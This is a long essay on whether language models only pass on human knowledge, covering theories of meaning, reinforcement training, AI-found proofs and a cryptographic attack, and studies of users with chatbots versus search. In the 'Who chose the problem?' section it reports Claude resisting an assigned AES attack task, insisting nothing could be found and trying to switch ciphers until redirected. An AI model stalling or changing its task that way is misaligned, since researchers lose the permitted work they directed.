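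If both parts are true, an LLM's words can have only derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because the biographer intends it to. The same word in the 423rd copy of the third printing also refers to him, because a chain of causes leads back to what the biographer wrote. Nobody has to supervise that chain, so if a page blows into a faulty photocopier, the accidental copies are still about Shakespeare.

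Lederman and Mahowald get from photocopies to new sentences by way of simpler models:

- A model that copies long stretches, like the one above with a four-word memory, is as good as a photocopier. Its sentences inherit their meaning whole.
- A model that draws single words at random inherits the meaning of each word. If it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", that is a fluke, like a sentence that the wind has drawn in sand, and the sentence as a whole means nothing.
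- A model that takes a sentence and replaces the name in it might write "Plato was born in 1564". This is new and false, but it is meaningful, because the model reliably keeps the structure of the original.

The last model succeeds because its output inherits a certain feature from the source text. A rough test is whether the output would change to match a different source text. They settle on intelligibility as the feature, meaning that someone could understand the sentence by the ordinary conventions of English. Grammar isn't enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense. LLMs write intelligible text because they were trained on it, and they would write gibberish if trained on gibberish. So the words in an LLM's new sentences get their meanings from the training text, and what holds those words together comes from that text's intelligibility.

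The bigram model above would fail this test. When it writes "head lice live for years", only the words in between connect "lice" to "years", so the result is probably a string of meaningful words rather than a false statement about lice. An LLM that wrote the same sentence would have made a mistake.

So far this helps the continuity view a good deal. It explains how a machine could write a sentence nobody had written before without being its author in the way a person would be.

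The difficulty comes from new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a name for them and describe their life. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though no text in the training data used it for him. In a second example, an LLM draws a picture out of typed characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. The parts didn't exist until the model drew them, so no earlier text can have referred to them.

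If these names refer to anything, and the LLM has no intentions, then some person's intentions must connect them to Robespierre or to the parts of the picture. There are four candidates, and the paper finds a difficulty with each:

| Whose intentions? | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| People who rated the model's outputs in training | Models that never had such training seem to write meaningful text too |
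| The developers, as a thermometer's maker intends every reading to stand for a temperature | Another team could build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are |
| The user who wrote the prompt | A random generator could produce the same prompt by chance |
| The reader | A reader could also learn something from a frog whose croak sounds like "rain" and which croaks only before rain, but the croak isn't a word |

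The paper considers the reader the most promising of these, but the comparison with libraries suggests that the developers deserve more credit. Many library systems give each new book a barcode number that no person chose, and the number refers to the book because somebody designed the system to number books. Companies that sell chatbots likewise design them to follow instructions, including instructions to make up a name. This explanation doesn't cover an LLM built by a team that only wants to measure probabilities, but it may cover the ones people use.

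The paper's own solution is simpler. If GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, the usual theory of how people introduce names applies unchanged. Attributing an intention to GPT-4 sounds less extravagant under interpretationism, the theory of mind that the paper considers. On this theory, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation gives predictions that are accurate, cover many different circumstances and are easy to work out.

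Saying that an apple wants to reach the ground explains nothing, because nobody can tell when it wants to fall until it falls. Saying that a friend wants coffee does explain something, because it helps predict that the friend will go to a café, stop after a few cups, and probably want coffee again tomorrow. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, fooled some users, but a list of its stock replies is a better guide to its behavior, including its mistakes, than any beliefs attributed to it.

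LLMs are more like the friend. Suppose a user tells one that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what else is likely to be true of Lu. The answer may be that Lu holds office hours and reads French. Anyone can predict this answer by assuming that the LLM believes what it was told, though no one could predict it from the training data and billions of parameters that in principle explain it. The method also works for some errors. If the LLM makes up a post for Lu at Harvard, one can guess that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

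None of this makes LLMs smart. Many philosophers think that fish and spiders have beliefs and desires, but as Lederman and Mahowald point out, few people worry about superintelligent fish. Interpretationism is also controversial. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for a compromise on which most LLM text has derivative meaning but the invented names have none. That would mean denying that a clear story about Marion Starlight is about anyone.

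Even so, the result is a problem for the "neither is smart" argument. The argument's conclusion could still be true, but nobody explains a library's behaviour by what it believes. If attributing beliefs to an LLM is the best way to predict it, then LLMs differ from libraries in a way that matters to anyone worried about machines with aims of their own.

### Training on right answers

Most of these arguments are about an LLM as a model of its training text. But developers now also train LLMs by reinforcement on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code. Ronacher (2026), a programmer, explains in a talk that training on text gives the model a broad starting point. The developers then let it try many tasks, score each attempt, and strengthen whatever led to good scores.

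Suppose that 60% of the people who write down the answer to a certain multiplication make the same mistake, and the other 40% get it right. A model that matches its training text will give the wrong answer 60% of the time. If a calculator then checks the model's answers, and each round of training doubles the odds of the right one, the probability of a right answer rises from 40% to 57%, 73%, 84%, 91% and then 96%. By then the model no longer matches the text, and it is much more reliable on this problem than the people who wrote it.

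The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* argues that reinforcement learning is proving wrong the critics who called LLMs "glorified autocomplete". *Richard Sutton, LLMs, and the Extended Brain* quotes Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as saying that LLMs have no goal, and so no sense of better or worse. Unlike text matching, reinforcement learning gives a model a goal, at least during training, by scoring its outputs.

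A defender of the continuity view can point out that this kind of training only strengthens what the model already does sometimes, because an answer that never came up could not be rewarded. On this view, the text still provides the raw material. This is a good reply for a single short answer, but it is weaker for a proof or a program with hundreds of steps, because every step may be familiar from the training text even though nobody has written the whole sequence.

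The authors of the view have said a few things that bear on the objection:

- Farrell and colleagues discuss training on human ratings, which they see as another way for people's knowledge to enter the model. That is fair for ratings. But the calculator in the example isn't passing on anyone's opinion, even if a person decided to use it.
- Shalizi grants in a footnote that developers can train a model away from the distribution of its source text, and he thinks the possibilities are huge. He mentions a hobbyist whose model draws pictures of a fantasy world and now learns almost entirely from the output of its own earlier versions. It is hard to see whose culture that model is retrieving.
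- The Knight First Amendment Institute paper says that LLMs are "not, in fact, optimizers". An optimizer adjusts their parameters during training, but the authors regard that as a different thing.

The last point is correct, but it doesn't show that a large language model lacks aims. A chess program that learned by playing against itself also stops adjusting its parameters when training ends, yet an opponent can still predict its moves better by assuming that it is trying to win. By the interpretationist standard, that is enough for the program to have an aim.

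Running LLMs as agents strengthens the objection. Philosophy of Computing's *Coding Agents for Philosophers, New Journal, Weekly Updates* argues that LLMs on their own stopped being a good guide to advancing abilities some time ago, and that coding agents are a better one. Someone who watches an agent run a program's tests, read the errors and revise the code until the tests pass will naturally explain this by saying the agent wants the tests to pass. That explanation is easy to use and usually predicts correctly what the agent will do.

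Farrell and colleagues allow that an artificial system could one day learn about the world and set its own goals as people do. In 2025 they thought that no system was close to this, and that large models weren't that kind of system. They could therefore say that their view covers the model but not an agent built from it. That would make the view easier to defend, but it would explain little about many of the systems now in use.

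### What the view predicts

Although the 2026 paper avoids predictions, the continuity view does imply some, and its authors have stated several of them elsewhere.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| LLMs are most accurate on what is common in their training data and least accurate on what is rare or new | LLMs do as well on unfamiliar problems as on familiar ones of the same difficulty |
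| LLMs pass on discoveries but seldom make useful ones | LLMs regularly find out things that none of their training text contains |
| More data and computing power won't turn LLMs into agents | Larger models pursue goals more steadily over long tasks |
| An LLM's answers depend on identifiable texts by identifiable people | Developers remove those texts, retrain the model, and its answers are just as good |

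Farrell and colleagues derive the first prediction from how training works. A model trained to be right on average will trade some accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. In the toy library, for example, the smoothed model would answer a question about head lice well but one about an insect that does live for years badly, because its answer would be based on the lice.

The third also appears in the *Science* paper. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper supports it with research by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, who found that LLMs tend to turn into "hot messes" the longer they reason. The fourth follows from what Shalizi says about influence functions. It is the most expensive to test because it requires training a large model twice.

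On whether LLMs will make culture more uniform, the *Science* paper gives reasons for expecting either result, so neither would count against it.

The first two predictions are testable only if someone decides beforehand what counts as new. Otherwise a defender can attribute almost any success to stored intellect, as with the trial and error in ARC-AGI-3, because every solution uses some method that somebody has written about. A fairer test would use problems posed after the model's training ended, have experts judge how closely each one resembles earlier work, and measure how quickly the model's results worsen as the resemblance decreases.

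The second prediction also depends on a claim about how LLMs learn. Programmable Mutter argues that LLMs learn from what people have written about the world and not from the world itself, so events don't correct them as they correct a child who drops a cup. That was a fair description of a chatbot that answered from its training, but an agent that runs a program and reads the error message does get corrected, though only by a computer. The correction lasts as long as the agent's notes do, or longer if its developers use the result in the next round of training.

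## Can a language model produce knowledge that no library holds?

If LLMs only pass on what people have found out, everything true they write should already be in a library somewhere. But it isn't obvious what a library contains. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago who had found an example himself, argued that the published literature holds "undiscovered public knowledge", conclusions that follow from what people have written but that nobody has drawn.

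### Fish oil and cold fingers

In Raynaud's disease, cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers close up. According to *EpiphaNet*, Swanson searched the medical literature on the disease and found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. He then looked for articles that discussed such blood changes without mentioning Raynaud's, and learned that dietary fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. So fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, which nobody had suggested before.

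One literature linked fish oil to changes in the blood, and another linked those changes to Raynaud's. Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles from the first with 34 from the second and found no citations connecting the two groups. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call two literatures complementary if together they reveal something that neither reveals alone. In 1989 Swanson could cite a controlled trial with 32 Raynaud's patients, which concluded that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold.

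Both premises were in the library, but so were the premises of many other ideas. Among 10,000 medical topics there are about 50 million pairs, and most pairs are linked by some third topic. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* used a program to rank everything connected to Raynaud's by the number of topics it shared with the disease. Fish oil came 1,025th, and 1,512th on a more refined measure. Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013) did better in *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*. They used software that extracts statements from articles and links them into chains, and recovered the hypothesis partly automatically. Unlike Swanson, though, they knew which hypothesis they were looking for.

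It is more useful to say that a library holds only what its documents state, not everything they imply. Otherwise, a textbook that lists the axioms of geometry would hold every theorem that follows from them, and no one who later proved such a theorem would have discovered anything. Under the narrower definition, Swanson's hypothesis was new in 1986. But the answer to almost any long multiplication is also new in this sense, and a calculator can produce it. A good test for LLMs therefore needs a result that no document states and that people have tried hard to find.

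### Teapots and compasses

Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik used an easier test in *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), where they argued that LLMs are very good at imitating what people have done and much worse at finding something new. One task was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The teapot is the useful object because it has a round base to trace. They also asked separately which object goes best with a compass, and the natural choice there is the ruler, because people associate the two.

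Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time, adults more than 95%, and GPT-4 about 75%. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, chose it less than 10% of the time, although it was far better at identifying which objects go together. The older model's result fits Gopnik's view of LLMs as cultural technologies quite well, since the model gave the usual association even when it was useless.

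The gap between the two models was much larger than the gap between GPT-4 and the children, so the weakness was already disappearing in 2023. The test is also less clear than it looks, because some people have written about tracing round a cup, and a model that picks the teapot may be imitating them. The ARC-AGI-3 games, most of which LLM agents now solve, are a closer match for Gopnik's earlier block machines. The full title of the 2023 paper says that children can do things that models "cannot (yet)", which rightly left room for models to improve.

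### The Erdős problems that weren't open

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, runs a website that records which are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the answers, and Weil deleted the post.

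GPT-5 had acted as an excellent search engine for these ten Erdős problems. A paper may solve such a problem in passing, in different notation and without mentioning Erdős, so a search for the problem's wording can easily miss it. An inverted index similarly doesn't connect "scalp" with "head". GPT-5 recognized the same questions in different words, which Bloom and his readers had not managed to do. OpenAI described the result incorrectly, but an accurate announcement would have been impressive.

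The episode also shows that an "open" label is weak evidence that no library holds the answer. The label is more reliable for a famous problem, whose solution specialists would notice, than for one of a thousand problems on a list. Models can also search the literature for an existing answer. Before Claude reported a new result about the Riemann zeta function in August 2026, it downloaded 54 papers to make sure nobody had already found it, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

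Models have since solved some Erdős problems without finding the answer in a paper. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* mentions two: OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, and a proof of problem 1196 that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, obtained with an LLM.

### Copied answers and learned procedures

A user who sees only a correct answer can't tell whether the model copied it or worked it out. Researchers have tried to find out by looking inside models and by changing the questions.

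In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny model to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, and the model saw only 30% of them. At first it simply memorized those. Much later in training, it began to get the others right as well. When the researchers took the model apart, they found that it turned each number into an angle and combined the angles with the rule

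cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

along with the matching rule for sines. The training examples contained no angles, so the model had found a procedure that nobody had shown it. It was a very small model with one very regular task, and this doesn't show that an LLM does the same with every question.

Tom McCoy and colleagues got more mixed results from GPT-4 that year. They asked it to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. It seems to have relied partly on the procedure and partly on guessing familiar phrases.

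In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to trace language models' answers back to training documents. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For simple mathematical problems, the influential documents usually didn't contain the answer. The same documents influenced many problems of one type, and some of them explained how to do the calculation. So the models answered factual questions by something like looking up the answer, but solved mathematical problems more by applying a method they had learned.

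At least in principle, a model that has learned procedures can reach answers nobody has written down. The 2026 results show how far this can go.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, meant to withstand quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) lists Leo Ducas among the international team behind it. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had passed two rounds of expert review in two years. Claude Mythos Preview then found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

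The scheme relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding the rotation that carries one such grid onto another is very hard. Some grids have symmetries. A square grid, for example, looks the same after a quarter turn. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a symmetry of the right kind could attack a scheme like HAWK, but they hadn't shown whether one could be found efficiently in HAWK's lattice. Claude found one, and breaking the smallest version of HAWK now takes about 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴, which is 67 million times fewer. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they need keys twice as long to be as secure as people had thought.

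The one Anthropic researcher who worked with Claude had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Claude ran as several agents at once. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, and another made it work.

The attack is easy to check because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that the code takes a few hours to break a weakened version of HAWK, which the designers had published as a challenge.

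Green also thinks that the attack involves no fundamentally new mathematics and extends well-known tools that "were lying around". That makes it seem similar to Swanson's discovery, because one paper explained what a symmetry would allow, other documents described HAWK's lattice, and nobody had connected them. But both of Swanson's links were in print before he started. In the HAWK case, the link between the paper and the other documents was missing, and Claude had to find it.

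### Waves, needles and a false hypothesis

When ripples in a round pond meet in the middle, they make a high peak for an instant. In 1991, Christopher Sogge posed the local smoothing conjecture, which is that the most extreme focusing of waves is always brief, so that at a typical moment the waves are much less concentrated. Yang (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* that Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and that OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in every dimension on 18 October 2026, using a new auxiliary differential equation.

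The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. Two months earlier, *Rotating needles in space* (Tao, 2026) had traced the conjecture's history up to Wang and Joshua Zahl's proof in three dimensions. People had supplied 35 years of partial results and methods, but the general proof was new.

The day after the model produced its proof, OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step of a proof follows from the ones before. Outside experts then advised the company on how to publish the result.

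On the same day, OpenAI announced another result that is even harder to explain as retrieval. The exponential time hypothesis is, roughly, the claim that the time needed to decide whether a logical formula can be made true must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Most specialists believed it, and hundreds of papers relied on it. Zhang (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, reports that OpenAI's system proved it false on 16 October and that a Lean version of the proof followed the next day. Merely repeating the usual view in its training text would have led the system to the opposite conclusion.

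### The invariant subspace problem

Claude's counterexample from the end of 2026 shows in more detail what a model adds to the papers it has read.

An operator, in this problem, is a linear rule that moves every point of a space. A subspace is invariant if the rule never moves a point out of it. Take the operator on the plane that doubles the first coordinate and triples the second:

T(x, y) = (2x, 3y)

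A point (x, 0) on the horizontal axis goes to (2x, 0), which is still on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. With complex numbers, every operator on a finite-dimensional space with two or more dimensions has at least one invariant line. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar holds in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, where a point can be an endless list of numbers whose squares have a finite sum. They asked whether every bounded operator, one that never stretches a point by more than some fixed factor, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

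Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes decades of attempts to solve the invariant subspace problem. In 1954 Aronszajn and Smith showed that one important class of operators has nontrivial invariant subspaces, and Victor Lomonosov extended their result in 1973. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators without such subspaces, but only in spaces more general than Hilbert spaces. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that every operator on a Hilbert space has one. Within days someone found a gap in the proof, and Cowen and Gallardo withdrew the paper when they couldn't close it.

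On 14 November 2026, Claude found an operator with no such subspace, so the answer is no. Nine days earlier, it had read a construction that OpenAI published in October. The construction solved a related problem about *hyperinvariant* subspaces, which must stay fixed under T and every operator that commutes with T. Two operators commute if the order in which they are applied makes no difference.

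The two problems are very different, because an operator can have many invariant subspaces but no nontrivial hyperinvariant ones. For example, let T double every vector in the plane. Every line through the origin is then invariant. But T commutes with every linear operator on the plane, and for any such line some operator moves it, so no line is hyperinvariant.

OpenAI's operator does have them. It is built from blocks, and the blocks are kept apart by projections that commute with the operator. A projection P flattens the space onto some smaller part of it, as a lamp overhead flattens an object onto its shadow. If P commutes with T, then for every point x

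T(Px) = P(Tx)

The right-hand side lies in the subspace that P projects onto, so T maps that subspace into itself, which makes it an invariant subspace. If Claude had copied OpenAI's operator, its answer would have been wrong. Claude instead linked copies of a block through small perturbations and took a limit over increasingly large finite spaces. It then argued by contradiction in its paper that no invariant subspace exists.

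A search in November would also have been misleading because it would have turned up papers arguing the opposite of what Claude proved. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) lists two from 2023, one by Enflo and one by Charles Neville, which argue that every operator on a Hilbert space of this kind has a nontrivial invariant subspace.

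Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument in Claude's five-page paper and helped improve the writing. The paper also came with a Lean proof. Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out that this proof differs in small ways from the written one, and that a computer can't tell whether the Lean statement is the one people meant. To check the statement, Go Check Yourself unfolded it to its basic definitions and confirmed that it was the Hilbert-space problem. It also rebuilt the proof from the source files, and three separate proof checkers accepted it.

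### Is this only recombination?

Defenders of the continuity view can reply that the models combine pieces that people made. The models often rely heavily on this earlier work. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, then corrected the announcement to credit Spanish researchers, who say the method is theirs. Diego Córdoba had worked on the problem for years, some of them with his student Luis Martínez Zoroa, according to *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026).

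But people also produce knowledge by recombining what is already known. Swanson's discovery combined two known facts that no one had put together before him. Suppose a proof has ten steps and a mathematician knows 1,000 techniques that could serve for each. There are then 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ possible sequences, nearly all of them useless. Even if every technique is in a library, someone has to find a sequence that works. If finding it counts as retrieval, then so does most human mathematics.

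Recombination is also harder to see in some results than in others. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed the Jacobian conjecture, which says roughly that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map reverses it. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* describes how Claude Fable 5 and the mathematician Levent Alpöge found a counterexample in three dimensions that people had missed for 87 years. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place, so no map can reverse it (Fortune, 2026). Monash Lens contrasts this result with ones that combine ideas from different fields, because the counterexample is remarkably simple.

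### Who chose the problem?

People chose these problems, and in at least one case a person also had to keep the model working on the problem. Alpöge credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with suggesting the Jacobian conjecture. When Anthropic asked Claude to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, Claude at first insisted that there was nothing easy to find, and later tried to switch to a different cipher. A researcher had to tell it several times to stick to the target before it found an attack between 200 and 800 times faster than the previous best.

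Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences expects people to remain essential for identifying promising questions and providing key ideas, according to a release quoted in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026). The part about questions fits the HAWK and AES cases better than the part about key ideas, because in both the key idea came from the model.

A doctoral student whose supervisor picks the problem still gets credit for solving it. Who chose the question matters a lot if the worry is about machines with aims of their own, but it has no bearing on where the answer came from. Models also sometimes solve a different problem from the one they were given. The August result on the zeta function began when someone at Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, then still open. Claude failed, but in the attempt it raised the proven lower bound on the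 share of the function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

### Proofs that nobody has understood yet

Defenders of the continuity view can give a stronger reply by using Farrell and Shalizi's comparison with markets. Trading produces prices that no trader knew beforehand, and the sciences contain far more knowledge than any one scientist has. Claude's proof fits this comparison because it built on OpenAI's construction and decades of work by other people. If language models are like markets, it is unsurprising that they produce new results, but this comparison is less reassuring than the one with a library.

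A mathematician who proves a theorem normally understands the proof before anyone else relies on it, but a model can produce a correct proof that nobody has understood. Mathew told Fortune that current models give mathematicians the "how" without the "why". Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, calls OpenAI's 6 October release of more than 700 papers a watershed, but finds the papers "atrociously written", careless about credit and in some cases wrong. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, have invited other mathematicians to help rewrite them. OpenAI itself describes its manuscripts as a form of "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

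In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) reports a common feeling among mathematicians that proofs were only ever a proxy for human understanding. If knowledge requires that someone understands it, then a model's proof becomes knowledge only when a person has worked through it. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a walkthrough of Claude's operator. This definition of knowledge is reasonable, and it leaves people with important work to do, but it matters less for results that people can use without understanding them. For example, the code that attacks HAWK recovers a key even if the person running it knows nothing about lattices.

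## Do people do better with a language model than with a search engine?

The code that attacks HAWK works equally well for everyone who runs it. Most uses of an LLM depend more on the user, who has to describe a problem and then decide what to do with the reply. So even a very capable model may not help its user much.

Researchers can measure this gap because an LLM can answer exam questions without a user. A library can't be tested this way because somebody has to choose the search terms and read the books, so its score always depends partly on the reader. An LLM can be scored alone or with a user, and most benchmark results come from testing it alone. To find out whether LLMs serve people better than search engines do, researchers have to compare people who use one with people who use the other.

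### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues made this comparison with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill in everyday life, revising each one until they agreed on the best response, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache while at the cinema with friends.

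Participants had to choose a response and name the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine, went straight to a website they trusted (usually the National Health Service's), or relied on what they already knew. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers. An answer counted as naming a relevant condition if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list.

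| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when given the whole scenario, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

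The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the LLM users. Odds are successes divided by failures, so the LLM users' success rate of at most 34.5% means odds of at most 34.5/65.5 = 0.53. Multiplying by 1.76 gives 0.93, which corresponds to a rate of 48%. The control group therefore named a relevant condition in at most about half of its answers, compared with at most about a third for the LLM users.

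The four groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. Participants did so 43% of the time, where guessing would give 20%, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models were also weaker at this task, averaging 56.3% when they worked alone.

### Where the answers got lost

The first loss, between the top two rows of the table, seems to come mostly from users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user gave only part of the necessary information in the first message, and only seven of those users added symptoms later. One person given the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

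The headache scenario described bleeding around the brain, which can kill. Two people given this scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Doctors interview their patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Librarians also ask readers what they really want to know. In this trial, the models' replies sometimes included requests for more information, but not reliably enough to make up for what people left out.

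The second loss was larger. The model named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, yet fewer than 34.5% of final answers included one. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Users then listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions.

Medical training doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which an LLM only slightly improved doctors' diagnoses. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

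The researchers also replaced the participants with a second LLM that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did with the same models. Their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A company that tests a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could easily think it is much more helpful than it is.

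It is less clear why the control group did better. Command R+ searches the web before it answers, and its users did no better than users of the other models, so access to current web pages can't be the whole reason. Health websites may have helped because they list the symptoms of a condition together, so readers can check their own symptoms against the list and notice something they hadn't thought of. A chatbot mostly responds to what the user has already mentioned. The scenarios also involved common conditions, which some people may have recognized without help.

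### Would a newer model have helped?

The researchers tested 2024 models and collected their data between August and October of that year. LLMs have improved enormously since then, but this alone might not help users much. The models named a relevant condition in 69% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of final answers included one, so users kept a relevant suggestion at most half the time. As a rough estimate, if a newer model named a relevant condition in every conversation and users still kept it half the time, they would be right in about 50% of cases, barely more than the control group.

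To do much better, the model would have to change the conversation, for example by asking about the missing symptoms or explaining why one condition is far more likely than the other two. Newer models may well do both. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it unclear whether real users will benefit. They found that benchmark scores were a poor guide to how well users did. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a topic while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

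### Learning about a topic

Someone who wants to learn about a subject needs to remember and use what they read, unlike someone with a headache, who needs one correct answer. In seven experiments with 10,462 people, *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) found that people who learned from LLM summaries developed shallower knowledge than people who learned from web links.

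In the basic task, participants looked up a topic with ChatGPT or Google and then wrote advice about it for a friend. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* explains that the researchers judged depth from participants' own reports, human judges and software that analysed the text. The ChatGPT users felt less invested in their advice, which was sparser and less original. In one experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how the writers had done their research. They found the advice based on LLM searches less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

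In some experiments, Melumad and Yun gave both groups identical facts to rule out the possibility that Google users had simply found more information, and the difference remained. It also remained when the LLM's summary came with live web links. Their explanation is that people who read separate pages learn more because they have to work out how the pages fit together, which an LLM does for them.

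*Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* similarly describes web search as taking more time and effort but making students compare sources. In another experiment, reported in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, people who did online research with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than people who used a search engine, but the search engine users seemed to go into more depth.

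A more recent trial, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's *Search or Chat?* (2026), found no such difference. In it, 194 people researched a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms or governments should ban bottled water. Half used a search engine and half a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. Everyone listed arguments for and against before and after the research, then explained their own position.

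| | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed afterwards | 2.58 | 2.77 |
| Quality of reasoning, out of 4 | 2.85 | 2.82 |
| Seconds spent with the tool | 329 | 479 |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The chatbot users spent almost 50% longer on the task, perhaps because they found it more engaging or had long replies to read. People who already held strong opinions tended to list fewer new arguments and reason less well whichever tool they used.

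The two results are compatible. The 2026 trial was much smaller and could easily have missed a modest difference. It used familiar topics, on which most people have little left to learn, and counted arguments right after the research. Melumad and Yun instead looked at how much effort people put into advice and how useful it was to others. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen call for studies that measure more than immediate learning.

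### Books, Google and ChatGPT

One experiment also included books, which brings it closer to the comparison with a library. In *Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?*, Yang, Shin and colleagues (2024) had 92 university students in South Korea study the solar system, statistical sampling and database systems. Each student studied one topic with textbooks, another with Google and the third with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The textbooks were PDF files with keyword search turned off, so students had to navigate them as they would a printed book.

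The students answered nine multiple-choice questions immediately afterwards, and the same questions in a different order two weeks later. On the first test, they did better after using Google or ChatGPT than after reading the textbooks. Two weeks later, they had retained more from the textbooks than from ChatGPT.

The experiment found no clear difference between ChatGPT and Google on either test. It also didn't support the common worry about passive learning, since students put similar effort into searching, reading and taking notes with all three sources. But they had to write down their questions and answers as they went, which may have kept the ChatGPT users more active than they would be at home. Students with better academic records learned more with every source.

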